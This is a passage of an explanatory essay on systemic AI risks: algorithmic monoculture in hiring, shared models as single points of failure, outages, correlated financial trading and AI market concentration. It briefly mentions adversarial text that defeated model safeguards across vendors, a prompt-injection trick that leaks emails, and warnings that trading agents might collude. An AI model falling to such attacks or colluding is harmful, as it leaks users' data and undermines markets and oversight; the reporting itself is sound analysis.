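Narayanan and Kapoor also see a danger in governments moving too slowly. People already ask chatbots about taxes and welfare because the rules are so complicated. If governments don't offer a reliable service, private companies with less accountability will offer one instead. They cite the law professor Nicholas Bagley, who argues that agencies obsessed with procedure perform badly and so lose the legitimacy that the procedures should protect. On this view, a city should test its chatbot properly and then launch it, which would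 also fit their general case for gradual adoption.

### How serious the proponents think it is

Narayanan and Kapoor give no separate estimate for eroded trust. They write that systemic risks as a group are "unlikely to be existential, but are still extremely serious". They are less alarmed than the World Economic Forum, which in January 2024 called false information the most severe short-term risk facing the world. They quote that ranking to dispute the emphasis on AI.

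The measured effects so far are smaller than "extremely serious" suggests. Politicians who falsely dismiss a story as misinformation gain a moderate amount of support, and the loss of informative letters costs a freelance market about 1 percent of its value. Both harms could grow as AI video improves and people use AI to write more of what they send each other, but people can also adapt, as employers did when they turned to work histories. The loss of news organizations would be harder to repair. An employer can change how it reads applications within a month, but a town whose newspaper has closed may wait years for another, and until then nobody is paid to check whether the video of the mayor is real.

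## Algorithmic monoculture when many institutions decide alike

Chatbots have made job applications more numerous and less informative, which gives employers another reason to let software sort them. Many employers buy that software from the same few vendors. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) defines algorithmic monoculture as a state in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) extends the term to similar algorithms built from the same parts or trained on the same data.

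They also named the harm that worries them, outcome homogenization, in which the same people get a bad result from every institution they deal with. It can happen without any software, as when recruiters at different firms share a prejudice. Narayanan and Kapoor's founding essay doesn't discuss this harm, so the case for worrying about it comes mostly from other researchers.

Monoculture is different from market concentration. A dominant vendor could build a separate model for each client, and the clients might then reject different people. Breaking up a monopoly wouldn't necessarily end a monoculture, because rival vendors could train their models on the same data and make the same mistakes.

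A monoculture can also shut people out without being biased against any group. Suppose a screening system marks down everyone who left a job in March, because a few such people in its training data were poor employees. The rule could affect men and women, or Black and white applicants, equally often, but every employer that used the system would reject the same people. Conversely, ten employers could all discriminate against older applicants and still turn away different individuals, so most older people eventually found work.

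### Ten employers, one applicant

Imagine ten employers that each reject half of their applicants, and someone who applies to all ten. If the employers decide independently, the chance of ten rejections is:

0.5^10 = 1/1,024

If ten employers each reject half of applicants independently, about 1 in 1,000 applicants will be rejected by all ten. If all ten use one system with the same pass mark, half of all applicants will be rejected everywhere. Each employer is as selective as before, so an auditor who checked them one at a time wouldn't notice any difference.

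Bommasani and colleagues measure homogenization by comparing what happens with what chance would produce:

homogenization = observed rate of failing everywhere / (failure rate at employer 1 × failure rate at employer 2 × … )

The ten independent employers score 1. The ten that share a system score 0.5 divided by 1/1,024, which is 512.

Dividing by the expected rate keeps a market full of inaccurate systems from looking homogeneous just because failures are common. But the score also depends heavily on the number of employers. Two employers that share a system and reject half of their applicants get a score of only 2, even though both reject the same half. The score is easier to interpret alongside the share of applicants rejected by every employer.

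The score also cannot show whether the rejections were mistakes. Ten hospitals would all reject a surgeon without a medical degree, even if each decided independently. A high score means that decisions agree, but researchers need other evidence to show that shared software caused the agreement or that the agreement is unfair.

### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hires

Monoculture can also harm employers, as Kleinberg and Raghavan proved with a simple model. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool, and neither knows exactly how good the candidates are. Each firm can have its own recruiter rank them or buy a ranking from a vendor. The two recruiters are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. The vendor's algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same list. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate on its list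 who is still available.

In the first case, the rival uses its recruiter. The firm then makes a better choice on average by buying the algorithm's ranking, whether it hires first or second, because that ranking is more accurate.

If the rival uses the algorithm, a firm that hires first still does better with the algorithm. A firm that hires second would get the runner-up on a list its rival has already used, while its own recruiter would provide a fresh opinion and might favor a strong candidate whom the algorithm ranks last. If the algorithm were only as accurate as the recruiter, the fresh opinion would be more useful, so the algorithm has to be better by some margin before the firm prefers it.

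Exactly at that margin, the firm is indifferent:

A + AA = H + AH

A is the expected value of the first firm's hire when it uses the algorithm, and H is the expected value when it uses its human recruiter. AA is the expected value of the second firm's hire when both firms use the algorithm, and AH is the expected value when the first firm uses the algorithm and the second uses its recruiter.

An accurate rival is also a bad one to follow, because it is more likely to have taken the best person. So AH is smaller than HH, the value of the second hire when both firms use recruiters. Putting these together gives:

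total with the shared algorithm = A + AA = H + AH < H + HH = total with two recruiters

If the algorithm's advantage slightly exceeds the required margin, each firm prefers the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both get worse hires on average than if neither had bought it. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

The proof assumes that whoever chooses second does better with a separate, equally accurate ranking than by taking the next candidate on the ranking already used. It also assumes that a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. Both assumptions hold in some standard models of ranking, but the first can fail when there are 15 candidates and the errors follow a different pattern. In another well-known model, sharing an algorithm makes no difference.

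The losses are also small in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples. With three candidates, the two firms lose about 4 percent of the value of their hires. In an example with three firms, each firm's average result falls from 0.552 to 0.551 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the algorithm is much better than the recruiters, the firms gain from sharing it. The theorem shows that accurate tools can make a market less accurate, but it gives little reason to expect great damage.

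### When one arbitrary rule applies everywhere

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman are concerned with applicants. Their 2022 argument has five steps:

1. Every screening system misjudges some qualified people, often because of accidental patterns in its training data.
2. A single employer that uses an arbitrary rule does not thereby wrong the people it rejects.
3. When many employers use the same system, or systems trained on the same data, the mistakes fall on the same people.
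4. Exclusion from much of an important area of life, such as work or credit, is a serious harm that needs a justification.
5. An arbitrary rule provides no justification, and even a rule that serves the employers' interests may not provide enough.

They conclude that arbitrary exclusion on this scale is morally wrong even though each decision might be acceptable by itself.

In the second step of their argument, Creel and Hellman reason that an applicant who objects to a pointless rule is really demanding that the employer pursue its own interests more efficiently, and employers don't owe applicants that. Racial discrimination is wrong for other reasons, and can be wrong even when it serves the employer's interests.

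Because they object to the repetition, they recommend breaking it up with randomness. Models that are equally accurate overall may wrongly reject different qualified people. If employers chose among these models at random for each decision, different firms would wrongly reject different people, and the employers would lose little or nothing.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) call exclusion the most prominent objection to monoculture, but they dispute the importance of passing the first screening. They argue that what matters is who finally gets a job, and that an applicant gains little from reaching a human recruiter who then hires someone else.

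### Do different systems fail the same people?

Creel and Hellman's third step is a factual claim. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues tested it in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) by auditing commercial AI services from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The services recognized spoken words, judged the emotion in faces or classified the sentiment of texts. The researchers compared three rival services on each of eleven datasets.

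In all eleven datasets, the three services failed together more often than would be expected by chance. On one set of spoken digits, for example, their error rates were about 22, 26 and 47 percent. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7 percent of the recordings, but they failed together on 12.9 percent, which gives a homogenization score of about 5.

Improving a service did little to reduce the failures it shared with its rivals. Cases that both rivals got wrong made up 27 percent of the mistakes a service could have fixed, but only about 10 percent of its gains when it improved. On one dataset, Amazon's service corrected 78 of these shared failures and created 78 new ones.

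Some cases are hard, which could explain part of the overlap. Toups and colleagues also examined how two AI models and two dermatologists judged 656 images of skin lesions. On the images that both dermatologists got right, the models' errors overlapped no more than chance predicts. The dermatologists' judgements were even more alike than the models', so replacing software with people wouldn't guarantee variety. But the models failed together most on the darkest skin, about 8 percentage points more often than expected, while the dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone.

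Bommasani and colleagues tested whether sharing parts makes models fail together. They trained models to predict outcomes such as whether a person had a job or health insurance, using the same people's records for some sets of models and separate samples for others. Sharing the records generally made the models' failures overlap more but hardly changed their accuracy. The overlap was greater for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit by race could have missed much of it.

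Sharing a large pretrained model of the kind developers adapt for many products had less consistent effects. Image models trained from scratch overlapped more than models built on a common base. Shared parts can therefore cause homogenization, but don't always.

Using language models from different suppliers gives institutions only limited protection against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed at random. Models from the same company agreed more, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

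Kim and colleagues then had language models rank real résumés for simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If all 20 firms had used one model, 75 percent of applicants would have got no interview anywhere. With randomly chosen models, the share fell to about 20 percent, still far above the 0.3 percent or so expected if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of the applicants without interviews may have been unsuitable, since every firm used the same job description.

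### What happened to four million job applications

More than 90 percent of American employers use software to screen or rank applicants, according to a 2021 report from Harvard Business School and Accenture. Researchers rarely see the software's decisions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a vendor that assessed applicants with online games. The records cover 3.4 million people and 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

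The games measured traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The models recommended 58 percent of applicants on average, and employers were unlikely to consider the rest. Applicants couldn't start afresh with each employer because pymetrics reused their game results for 330 days. Some companies even used the same model.

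Among people who applied for four positions, 10 percent were recommended for none. If the decisions had been independent, about 3 percent would have been rejected every time at the vendor's average rejection rate, though this comparison is rough because some positions were more selective than others. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4 percent were recommended for none.

The researchers also had pymetrics score 939 applicants with 495 of its models. Every applicant passed at least 52 of them. But an applicant would have had to try about 25 models, chosen from those that similar applicants faced, to reduce the risk of failing all of them to below 0.1 percent. If the models' decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough.

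Bommasani and colleagues contrast these results with an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies and found repeated rejection about as common as it would be if the companies decided independently. Bommasani's group takes this as a sign that the extra homogeneity may come from centralized screening. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and good recruiters would agree about some of them without sharing any software.

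The pymetrics records don't show how well applicants would have done the job, so it is unclear whether matching decisions were fair or came from a shared error. The records also come from one vendor with an unusual method, and most people in them applied for only one position. They are good evidence that rejections from a single vendor coincide, but weak evidence that many people lost their livelihoods as a result.

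Pooling many employers' decisions also hid racial disparities. American regulators look more closely when one group's success rate is less than four fifths of the most successful group's. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.9. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined positions separately, about 11 percent had a significant disparity against Black applicants, with a ratio below 0.8. Those positions received 26 percent of the applications from Black applicants.

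Discrimination law offers some people a way to challenge repeated rejection. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software and got none of them. In July 2024, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday could face claims as an agent of those employers. In May 2025, she let the age-discrimination claim go forward as a collective action that other applicants aged 40 and over could join. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

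The case matters for monoculture because it targets the vendor, the only party whose software is used in all of the decisions. But it wouldn't help the kind of person Creel and Hellman have in mind, someone whom a shared system rejects everywhere for a reason unrelated to age, race, disability or another protected trait.

### If the number of jobs is fixed

Hedden and Raghavan challenge the idea that monoculture excludes more people, pointing out that a job one applicant fails to get usually goes to another. If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten end up without one whether or not the employers share an algorithm. Someone ranked second on a shared list can still get the next job after the first employer hires the top candidate.

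The objection applies to the example of the ten employers, where half of the applicants fail everywhere only because each employer is assumed to keep the same pass mark. Employers with vacancies left over would have to lower it. Kim and colleagues similarly assume in their simulation that each firm interviews a fixed quarter of the applicants.

Monoculture could still do harm if it left the same people jobless year after year, but separate algorithms can do that too. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. Each firm hires its first choice, so A and C get jobs and B doesn't. If both rankings reverse the following year, B is still left without a job.

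The argument works less well for credit than for jobs. An employer with a vacancy usually needs to fill it, but a bank that turns down a borrower doesn't have to lend the money to someone else. If every bank adopts the same overcautious model, the total number of loans can fall. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that even in hiring, searches may fail when many firms pursue the same few candidates.

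Some applicants may do better under a monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan describe a model by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg in which firms make offers at the same time. If all the firms use one algorithm, a candidate who gets one offer gets an offer from every firm, and can choose their favourite employer. Sending out more applications also brings less advantage, which helps people who can't apply widely. These gains go only to people who get jobs, though.

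In the same model, separate algorithms can be better at finding the best people because their independent errors tend to cancel out. Hedden and Raghavan reply that one system could average all of these assessments. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, such a combined system chose the best workers, followed closely by separate algorithms, and an ordinary shared algorithm came last. But the combined system needs all the information that separate employers would have gathered, and Hedden and Raghavan admit that collecting it may cost too much.

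A shared system can also be better than many poor ones because it is easier to inspect. An auditor who finds a fault in one algorithm can correct it for every employer at once, while a thousand prejudiced managers would have to be corrected one by one. Firms also have a reason to leave a bad monoculture, since a firm with new information can hire good people whom the others overlook. Hedden and Raghavan cite a result showing that when firms can choose freely between shared and independent rankings, the total value of their hires is at least half of the best possible total.

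They take exclusion less seriously than the objection that a shared system could stop a market from learning about unusual candidates, even if it fills every job. If a few recruiters happen to skip a good candidate's profile, a hiring platform may show it less often, and nobody will discover the mistake. In their simulation, people repeatedly chose between two options of unknown quality and always picked the one with the better record so far. People were more likely to miss the better option when everyone shared a single record than when separate groups kept their own.

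### Bad tools and old formulas

The argument that firms will abandon a bad shared system assumes that they care about finding the best people. Arvind Narayanan's account of the hiring market gives a reason to doubt this. In his Capitalisn't interview, he explained his remark that "Broken AI is often appealing to broken institutions" using the example of video-interview software he had likened to a random-number generator. He thought employers used it because their hiring process already worked badly and the software let them continue it more cheaply, not because it had fooled them.

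Narayanan was criticizing worthless software, not monoculture, but the two problems make each other worse. If a thousand employers each picked applicants at random, someone rejected by one could still be hired by another. But if they all buy a tool that gives the same video the same meaningless score, an applicant with a low score is at a disadvantage with all of them. Employers who don't mind the errors won't pay for a better tool.

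Narayanan and Kapoor's research also suggests that the newest AI has had little influence on many consequential decisions. *Against Predictive Optimization*, their review with colleagues of about fifty prediction tools, covered areas such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. According to their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the tools mostly used forms of regression, an old technique that adds up a small number of weighted factors. Few used more complex methods, and none used transformers, the design behind today's chatbots.

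This is a good reason not to assume that a few language models already decide who gets bail or insurance. Where institutions still use older methods, the correlated errors that Kim and colleagues found are a future risk. But simple models can form a monoculture too, since lenders can share a basic credit formula as easily as a chatbot. Bommasani and colleagues' experiments with shared data included a form of regression, and the pymetrics records show that employers relied on one vendor's models for years before chatbots became popular. Slow adoption may delay a monoculture of language models, but it can also keep institutions using an old formula long after someone has found its faults.

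### Who considers the harm serious

Narayanan and Kapoor have not estimated how severe outcome homogenization is, and the strongest claims come from scholars who study it directly. In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that being rejected from every job or school seriously harms a person, because it can leave them unable to support a family or get an education. They added that whether this is unjust depends on context. After studying the pymetrics records, Bommasani and his co-authors urged government agencies to monitor monoculture in hiring. Creel and Hellman think the harm grows with the share of opportunities a person loses and the importance of those opportunities.

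Raghavan, who helped prove the theorem about worse hires, now concludes with Hedden that monoculture is "less problematic than its critics have supposed". *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) similarly finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it models. But overall welfare can remain high while particular people fare very badly, so this result doesn't answer Creel and Hellman.

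Bommasani now works with Narayanan and Kapoor at their research organization, STABL, which brings the study of monoculture closer to the normal-technology view. Kapoor and colleagues say STABL will measure specific benefits and harms of AI. For hiring, the most useful measurement would be how well people perform in a job after every algorithm has rejected them. Researchers could learn this if some employers hired a few of these applicants anyway.

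## Shared models that fail together

When employers share a screening model, the applicants it rejects are harmed most. But sharing a model also puts the institutions themselves at risk, because one fault or attack can hit all of them at once. The model is a *single point of failure*, a component whose failure brings down everything that depends on it. Narayanan and Kapoor warn of this kind of monoculture in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, where they argue against licensing and other nonproliferation policies. Such policies would leave fewer suppliers, so more products would rely on the same models, and an attacker could use one flaw against all of them.

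Proponents also argue that nonproliferation makes society brittle. A government that relies on keeping AI in a few hands has few other defenses if someone steals a model or its safety training fails. Fewer researchers could also look for flaws, because only the licensed companies' own staff would have the deep access needed.

### Do restrictions lead to shared flaws?

Whether restrictions reduce the number of suppliers depends on how governments design them. An expensive licence favours large companies, while a cheap one that requires a standard set of tests might drive out few of them. Export controls could even add suppliers, if a country that can't buy foreign AI builds its own.

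Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nonproliferation is infeasible, because the technical knowledge is already widespread, training costs keep falling and malicious actors can ignore licensing rules. The policy could fail and still concentrate the market if only law-abiding companies follow the rules.

Many customers can share one model even when there are many suppliers. If fifty companies sell AI but 90 percent of customers choose one of them, a flaw in that company's model does almost as much damage as a flaw in a monopolist's. The market may also concentrate without restrictions, because leading models are expensive to build. The Financial Stability Board coordinates the work of financial regulators for the G20 countries. Its report *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) found that financial firms often have to choose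 between a leading supplier's generative AI and none at all, although new suppliers of cheaper open models had entered the market. This suggests that nonproliferation would worsen an existing dependence on leading suppliers, which would remain even if nonproliferation were rejected.

Products built on the same model don't all face the same danger. Suppose one company lets a model read and send email, and another uses it only to sort invoices. A trick that makes the model ignore its instructions could leak confidential emails at the first company, but might only misfile a few bills at the second. Limiting what each system can do, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, reduces the harm from a shared flaw even if everyone keeps the same supplier.

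Rival models can share security flaws as well as the mistakes that Kim and colleagues measured. In 2023 the computer scientist Andy Zou and colleagues designed text to defeat the safeguards of freely available models, and found that it often also worked on ChatGPT. It rarely worked on Anthropic's Claude 2, so using a second supplier gave some protection, but how much depended on the supplier.

### What became of the 2003 warning

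Narayanan and Kapoor's example of Windows worms comes from an older debate. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through Windows computers around the world. The next month, *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that Microsoft's dominance was a security risk. According to EDRi, a European digital rights group, the paper compared that dominance to monoculture in farming and urged governments to treat competition policy as part of security policy. *Microsoft Monopoly Puts Computing at Risk* (Ward, 2003) quotes the paper's conclusion that "the goal must be to break the monoculture".

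The report was controversial. Its publisher was a trade association that had long campaigned against Microsoft. The lead writer, Daniel Geer, lost his job at the security company @stake, which said he had released the report without its approval.

Internet News' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* quotes the analyst Michael Gartenberg, who thought monoculture had nothing to do with the problem. He argued that attackers go after whatever is popular, and that Macintosh users regularly suffered from viruses in the early 1990s, when Apple had a larger share of the market. He was probably right that breaking up the monoculture wouldn't stop the attacks. But if four systems each had a quarter of the market, a worm written for one would reach far fewer computers.

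Governments didn't break up Microsoft, and most desktop computers kept running Windows. In 2006 Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would scramble its code so that an attack on one computer would be less likely to work on the next. Geer told eWeek (*IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, 2006) that the risk from the monoculture was unchanged, but that Microsoft's new direction gave him a sense of "total vindication". Microsoft had added variety without giving up its monopoly, much as Creel and Hellman later proposed adding randomness to hiring software.

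Attackers continued to exploit shared flaws. In May 2017, two months after Microsoft released a patch, the WannaCry worm infected more than 200,000 Windows computers in about 150 countries and forced English hospitals to cancel appointments. So Geer and colleagues were right about how the damage would spread, but no worm has brought down computing as a whole.

### How large outages get and how long they last

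The largest recent failures came from mistakes rather than attacks, and most did not involve AI models. They still show how organizations that depend on the same supplier can fail together.

| Failure | Cause | Scale | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Faulty update to security software | About 8.5 million Windows computers | Fix in 78 minutes, but about six days to get 97% of computers back |
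| OpenAI, June 2025 | Routine update that cut servers off from the network | ChatGPT and products built on OpenAI's models, partly down | More than 10 hours |
| Amazon Web Services, October 2025 | Fault in the system that directs traffic to a database | Banks, games and messaging apps in many countries | About 15 hours |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Oversized file in a tool for detecting bots | Many websites, including X and ChatGPT | About 6 hours |

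CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update quickly, but the affected computers couldn't start, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Microsoft estimated that the update had hit less than 1 percent of Windows computers, but the disruption was large because airlines, hospitals and banks had chosen the same product. Overall market share can therefore understate the danger.

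The OpenAI failure is closest to what Narayanan and Kapoor describe, because it also affected other companies' products. It did much less damage than CrowdStrike's, partly because people could do most of the work themselves or wait. The Financial Stability Board similarly found in 2025 that financial firms made little use of generative AI for critical functions. If firms come to depend on it more, an outage of the same length will do more damage. Slow adoption would at least give firms time to arrange a backup.

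A backup model doesn't help when a cloud fails if it runs on the same cloud as the main model. During the Amazon outage, competing apps failed together because they all rented computers from Amazon. The Financial Stability Board warns that some technology companies now supply both the AI models and the infrastructure that runs them. A bank that buys two models may therefore still depend on one supplier.

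In November 2026 a series of outages within a week led to speculation about a common cause. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, United Airlines, Marriott and the National Security Agency. A separate fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded planes across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the failures were linked or came from a cyberattack.

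The cluster is therefore not evidence that one failure set off the others, but some of the outages show how far a single fault can reach. More than 450 million people use the Microsoft services that failed, according to *What's Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel* (McMillan, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the email outage lasted 19 hours. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer, and said AI wasn't the cause.

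AI played an indirect part in at least one case. Researchers had recently used AI to help find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organizations were hurrying to patch them. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that some systems at the NSA failed to restart after the patching. A flaw in shared software can cause trouble in many places even if nobody exploits it, because everyone has to install the repair at the same time.

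### When one strong supplier is safer

A large supplier can afford a better security team than a hundred small ones. It sees attacks on all its customers, so an attempt against one can help it protect the rest. And if it runs the model on its own computers and customers use it over the internet, it can repair the flaw for everyone at once, without customers having to install anything. Blaster and WannaCry did so much damage because many computer owners hadn't installed patches that already existed.

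This is a serious problem for the comparison with Windows. It also complicates Narayanan and Kapoor's proposed remedy of more open models, because once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't update their copies. A popular open model with a serious flaw would be more like Windows in 2003 than ChatGPT is. Justin Cappos, a security researcher at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI is better at exploiting bugs than at creating patches for them. If he is right, slow patching will become more dangerous.

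The ability to update everyone at once also made CrowdStrike's mistake so damaging. Suppliers can reduce this risk by sending an update to a few customers first and waiting to see whether anything breaks, as CrowdStrike later promised to do. The wait makes this approach better suited to routine changes than to urgent fixes for flaws that criminals are already using.

When hospitals use different suppliers, each may have failures more often, but they are less likely to all fail at once. Suppose ten hospitals can either share one strong supplier, which has a serious failure in 1 year out of 100, or each use a different, weaker supplier, which fails in 1 year out of 20, independently of the others.

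| | One strong supplier | Ten weaker suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of hospitals hit per year | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Chance that at least one is hit in a year | 1% | 40% |
| Chance that all ten are hit in the same year | 1% | About 1 in 10 trillion |

If each failure does the same damage however many others there are, the strong supplier is five times better. But patients can go to another hospital when one is down, and have nowhere to go when all ten are. Suppose that damage grows with the square of the number of hospitals hit, and that failures in the same year overlap:

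average damage with one supplier = 0.01 × 10² = 1

average damage with ten suppliers = (10 × 0.05 × 0.95) + (10 × 0.05)² ≈ 0.73

The weaker suppliers now do less harm on average, even though they fail five times as often. Using different suppliers is worthwhile when institutions can stand in for each other and a simultaneous failure is much worse than a series of separate ones. The suppliers also need to fail for different reasons, which may not happen if they share a cloud provider or training data.

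Diversity can do harm when an attacker needs to breach only one system. If all ten hospitals hold the same patients' records, a thief can steal them from whichever has the weakest defences, and the chance of a theft rises from 1 percent to 40 percent. The case against nonproliferation is therefore stronger for essential services than for secrets that many institutions share.

### Financial firms that trade alike

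In financial markets, similar models can cause trouble even when none of them malfunctions. One fund can usually find buyers for $50 million of shares. But if similar models lead twenty funds to sell that much of the same shares at once, the price has to fall until someone will buy the full $1 billion. The lower price may then lead the models to recommend more selling. The Financial Stability Board's 2024 report on AI, quoted in Investment Executive, warned that common models and data could also make firms' lending and pricing decisions more alike.

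Narayanan and Kapoor mention the Flash Crash of May 2010, a well-known failure of automated trading in which American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. They use it to show that regulators can respond, since it led to new curbs such as circuit breakers, which pause trading after a steep fall. These pauses give people time to step in, but they don't make traders' models less similar.

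In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board reported "little empirical evidence" that correlations caused by AI affect market outcomes. But regulators had little data that could have shown such an effect. The board surveyed authorities in 19 jurisdictions and found that only a few collected data on the problem, and there was no direct measure of how AI models interact in markets.

The board does cite a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, which found that trading volume, the variability of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices were associated with ChatGPT outages. This suggests that enough investors use ChatGPT to affect trading, though it doesn't show that they make the same trades.

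The Bank of England has become more worried as AI agents, which can act without a person approving each step, have spread in finance. Its deputy governor Sarah Breeden warned in June 2026 that trading agents could amplify price swings if they reacted in unison, and that they might require new regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). In November Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, said that such agents might also collude and threaten the supply of ready buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The committee's assessment that month raised similar concerns about agents responding to similar information (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*). All of these warnings concern what could happen, and none is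 a report of a crash that AI agents have caused.

Regulators currently consider cyberattacks more urgent. In an August 2026 letter to G20 finance ministers and central bankers, Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board and is governor of the Bank of England, called them the "most immediate concern" from the most advanced AI. He advised preparing for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). Bailey wants firms to be able to rebuild critical systems from scratch. Britain's National Risk Register describes a worst case in which an attack overwrites financial data, restoring systems takes years, and people who no longer trust their account balances rush to withdraw their money.

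Bailey's emphasis on recovery is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience, but he also wants governments to take steps to ensure that companies release advanced models safely. In October 2026 the board published 12 recommended practices for financial firms that adopt AI. The law firm Orrick (2026) notes that the board did not design them for the risks of the most advanced models, though some would help, and does not intend them as an international standard. For correlated trading, the board's 2025 report suggests the more basic step of counting how many firms use each of the most popular models.

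## Entrenched corporate power

A bank that depends on one AI supplier has to live with the supplier's decisions as well as its breakdowns. The supplier can raise prices, withdraw a model the bank relies on, or offer the bank's customers a competing service. It may also be rich enough to influence the laws that would restrain it. Corporate power in AI therefore takes three forms:

- *market power*, the ability to raise prices, lower quality or keep rivals out
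- *infrastructure power*, control over something other firms need, such as chips or computing capacity
- *political power*, the ability to shape the rules that apply to the company

Corporate power is entrenched when competitors, voters, courts and regulators can no longer readily correct it. Size alone does not make it entrenched. Suppose 70 percent of a country's people use the same chatbot but can switch to another in a minute. The company that runs it still has to keep its users happy. A cloud company with 30 percent of its market may be more entrenched if its customers would need two years to move their data and software elsewhere.

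*Too little, too late* (Baer and Wheeler, 2026) argues that antitrust cases brought after the fact are too slow for technology markets. Even if a court eventually rules against a monopolist, the rivals that the monopolist harmed may have closed by then.

Narayanan and Kapoor list concentrated power as a systemic risk but do not explain how AI would produce it. Lawyers, economists and campaigners have provided most of that explanation.

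### How a lead could become permanent

The argument runs in five steps:

1. Training a leading model is expensive, but answering one more question is cheap, so the supplier with the most customers has the lowest average cost.
2. More users also generate more data, which the supplier can use to improve its model and attract still more users.
3. Companies that own chips, data centres or popular software can favour their own models and charge rivals for what they need.
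4. The money that results pays for lobbying and election campaigns.
5. Favourable rules then shield the leaders from competitors and regulators.

The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have made the best-known case for the first two steps. They argue that AI may be a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. In symbols:

C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where Q = Q₁ + Q₂

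C is the cost of production and Q is the total quantity that customers want. Railways are the classic example. If laying a line costs $9 billion and running all the trains costs $1 billion, one company can serve everyone for $10 billion. Two companies with a line each would together spend $19 billion to carry the same passengers.

For the third step, Mihir Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* compares AI with older infrastructure. Kshirsagar, a former antitrust litigator who runs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, points out that American railroads charged farmers by weight and distance, couldn't see which farms were most productive, and had little ability to start farming themselves. Farmers therefore kept most of the gains from cheap transport.

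Companies that rent out AI models face fewer limits than railroads and electric utilities, whose prices regulators eventually capped. No regulator caps what the AI companies charge. They can also see from usage which of their customers' products are succeeding, and Microsoft and Google already sell office software that competes with those products. If a start-up builds a popular contract-checking tool on Google's model, Google can see the demand and add the feature to its own software.

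Owning data centres is also financially safer than developing models. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google profit from developers' growing need for computing power and can afford losses that would ruin a smaller company.

### Which markets are concentrated, and which are settled

The table gives approximate shares for 2025. The cloud figures come from Synergy Research Group. The model figures come from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, and are based on its estimates of what businesses spend on language models.

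| Market | Leading companies | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML | 100% |
| Contract chip manufacturing | TSMC | 70% |
| AI chips for data centres | Nvidia | 80% or more |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 29%, 20%, 13% |
| Language models for businesses | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | 40%, 27%, 21% |

Antitrust authorities often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding up the results. American merger guidelines treat a total above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The three leaders alone give:

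cloud: 29² + 20² + 13² = 1,410

models: 40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770

Nvidia's share gives the AI chip market a score of at least 6,400. By this measure, the market for models is less concentrated than the chip market but more concentrated than the cloud computing market.

The scores don't measure how entrenched the leaders are. Menlo Ventures estimated that OpenAI had 50 percent of business spending on models in 2023 and Anthropic 12 percent, but Anthropic took the lead within two years. Amazon has led the cloud market since its early days, so the leaders in cloud computing look more entrenched, even though that market is less concentrated.

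### The case that AI is not a natural monopoly

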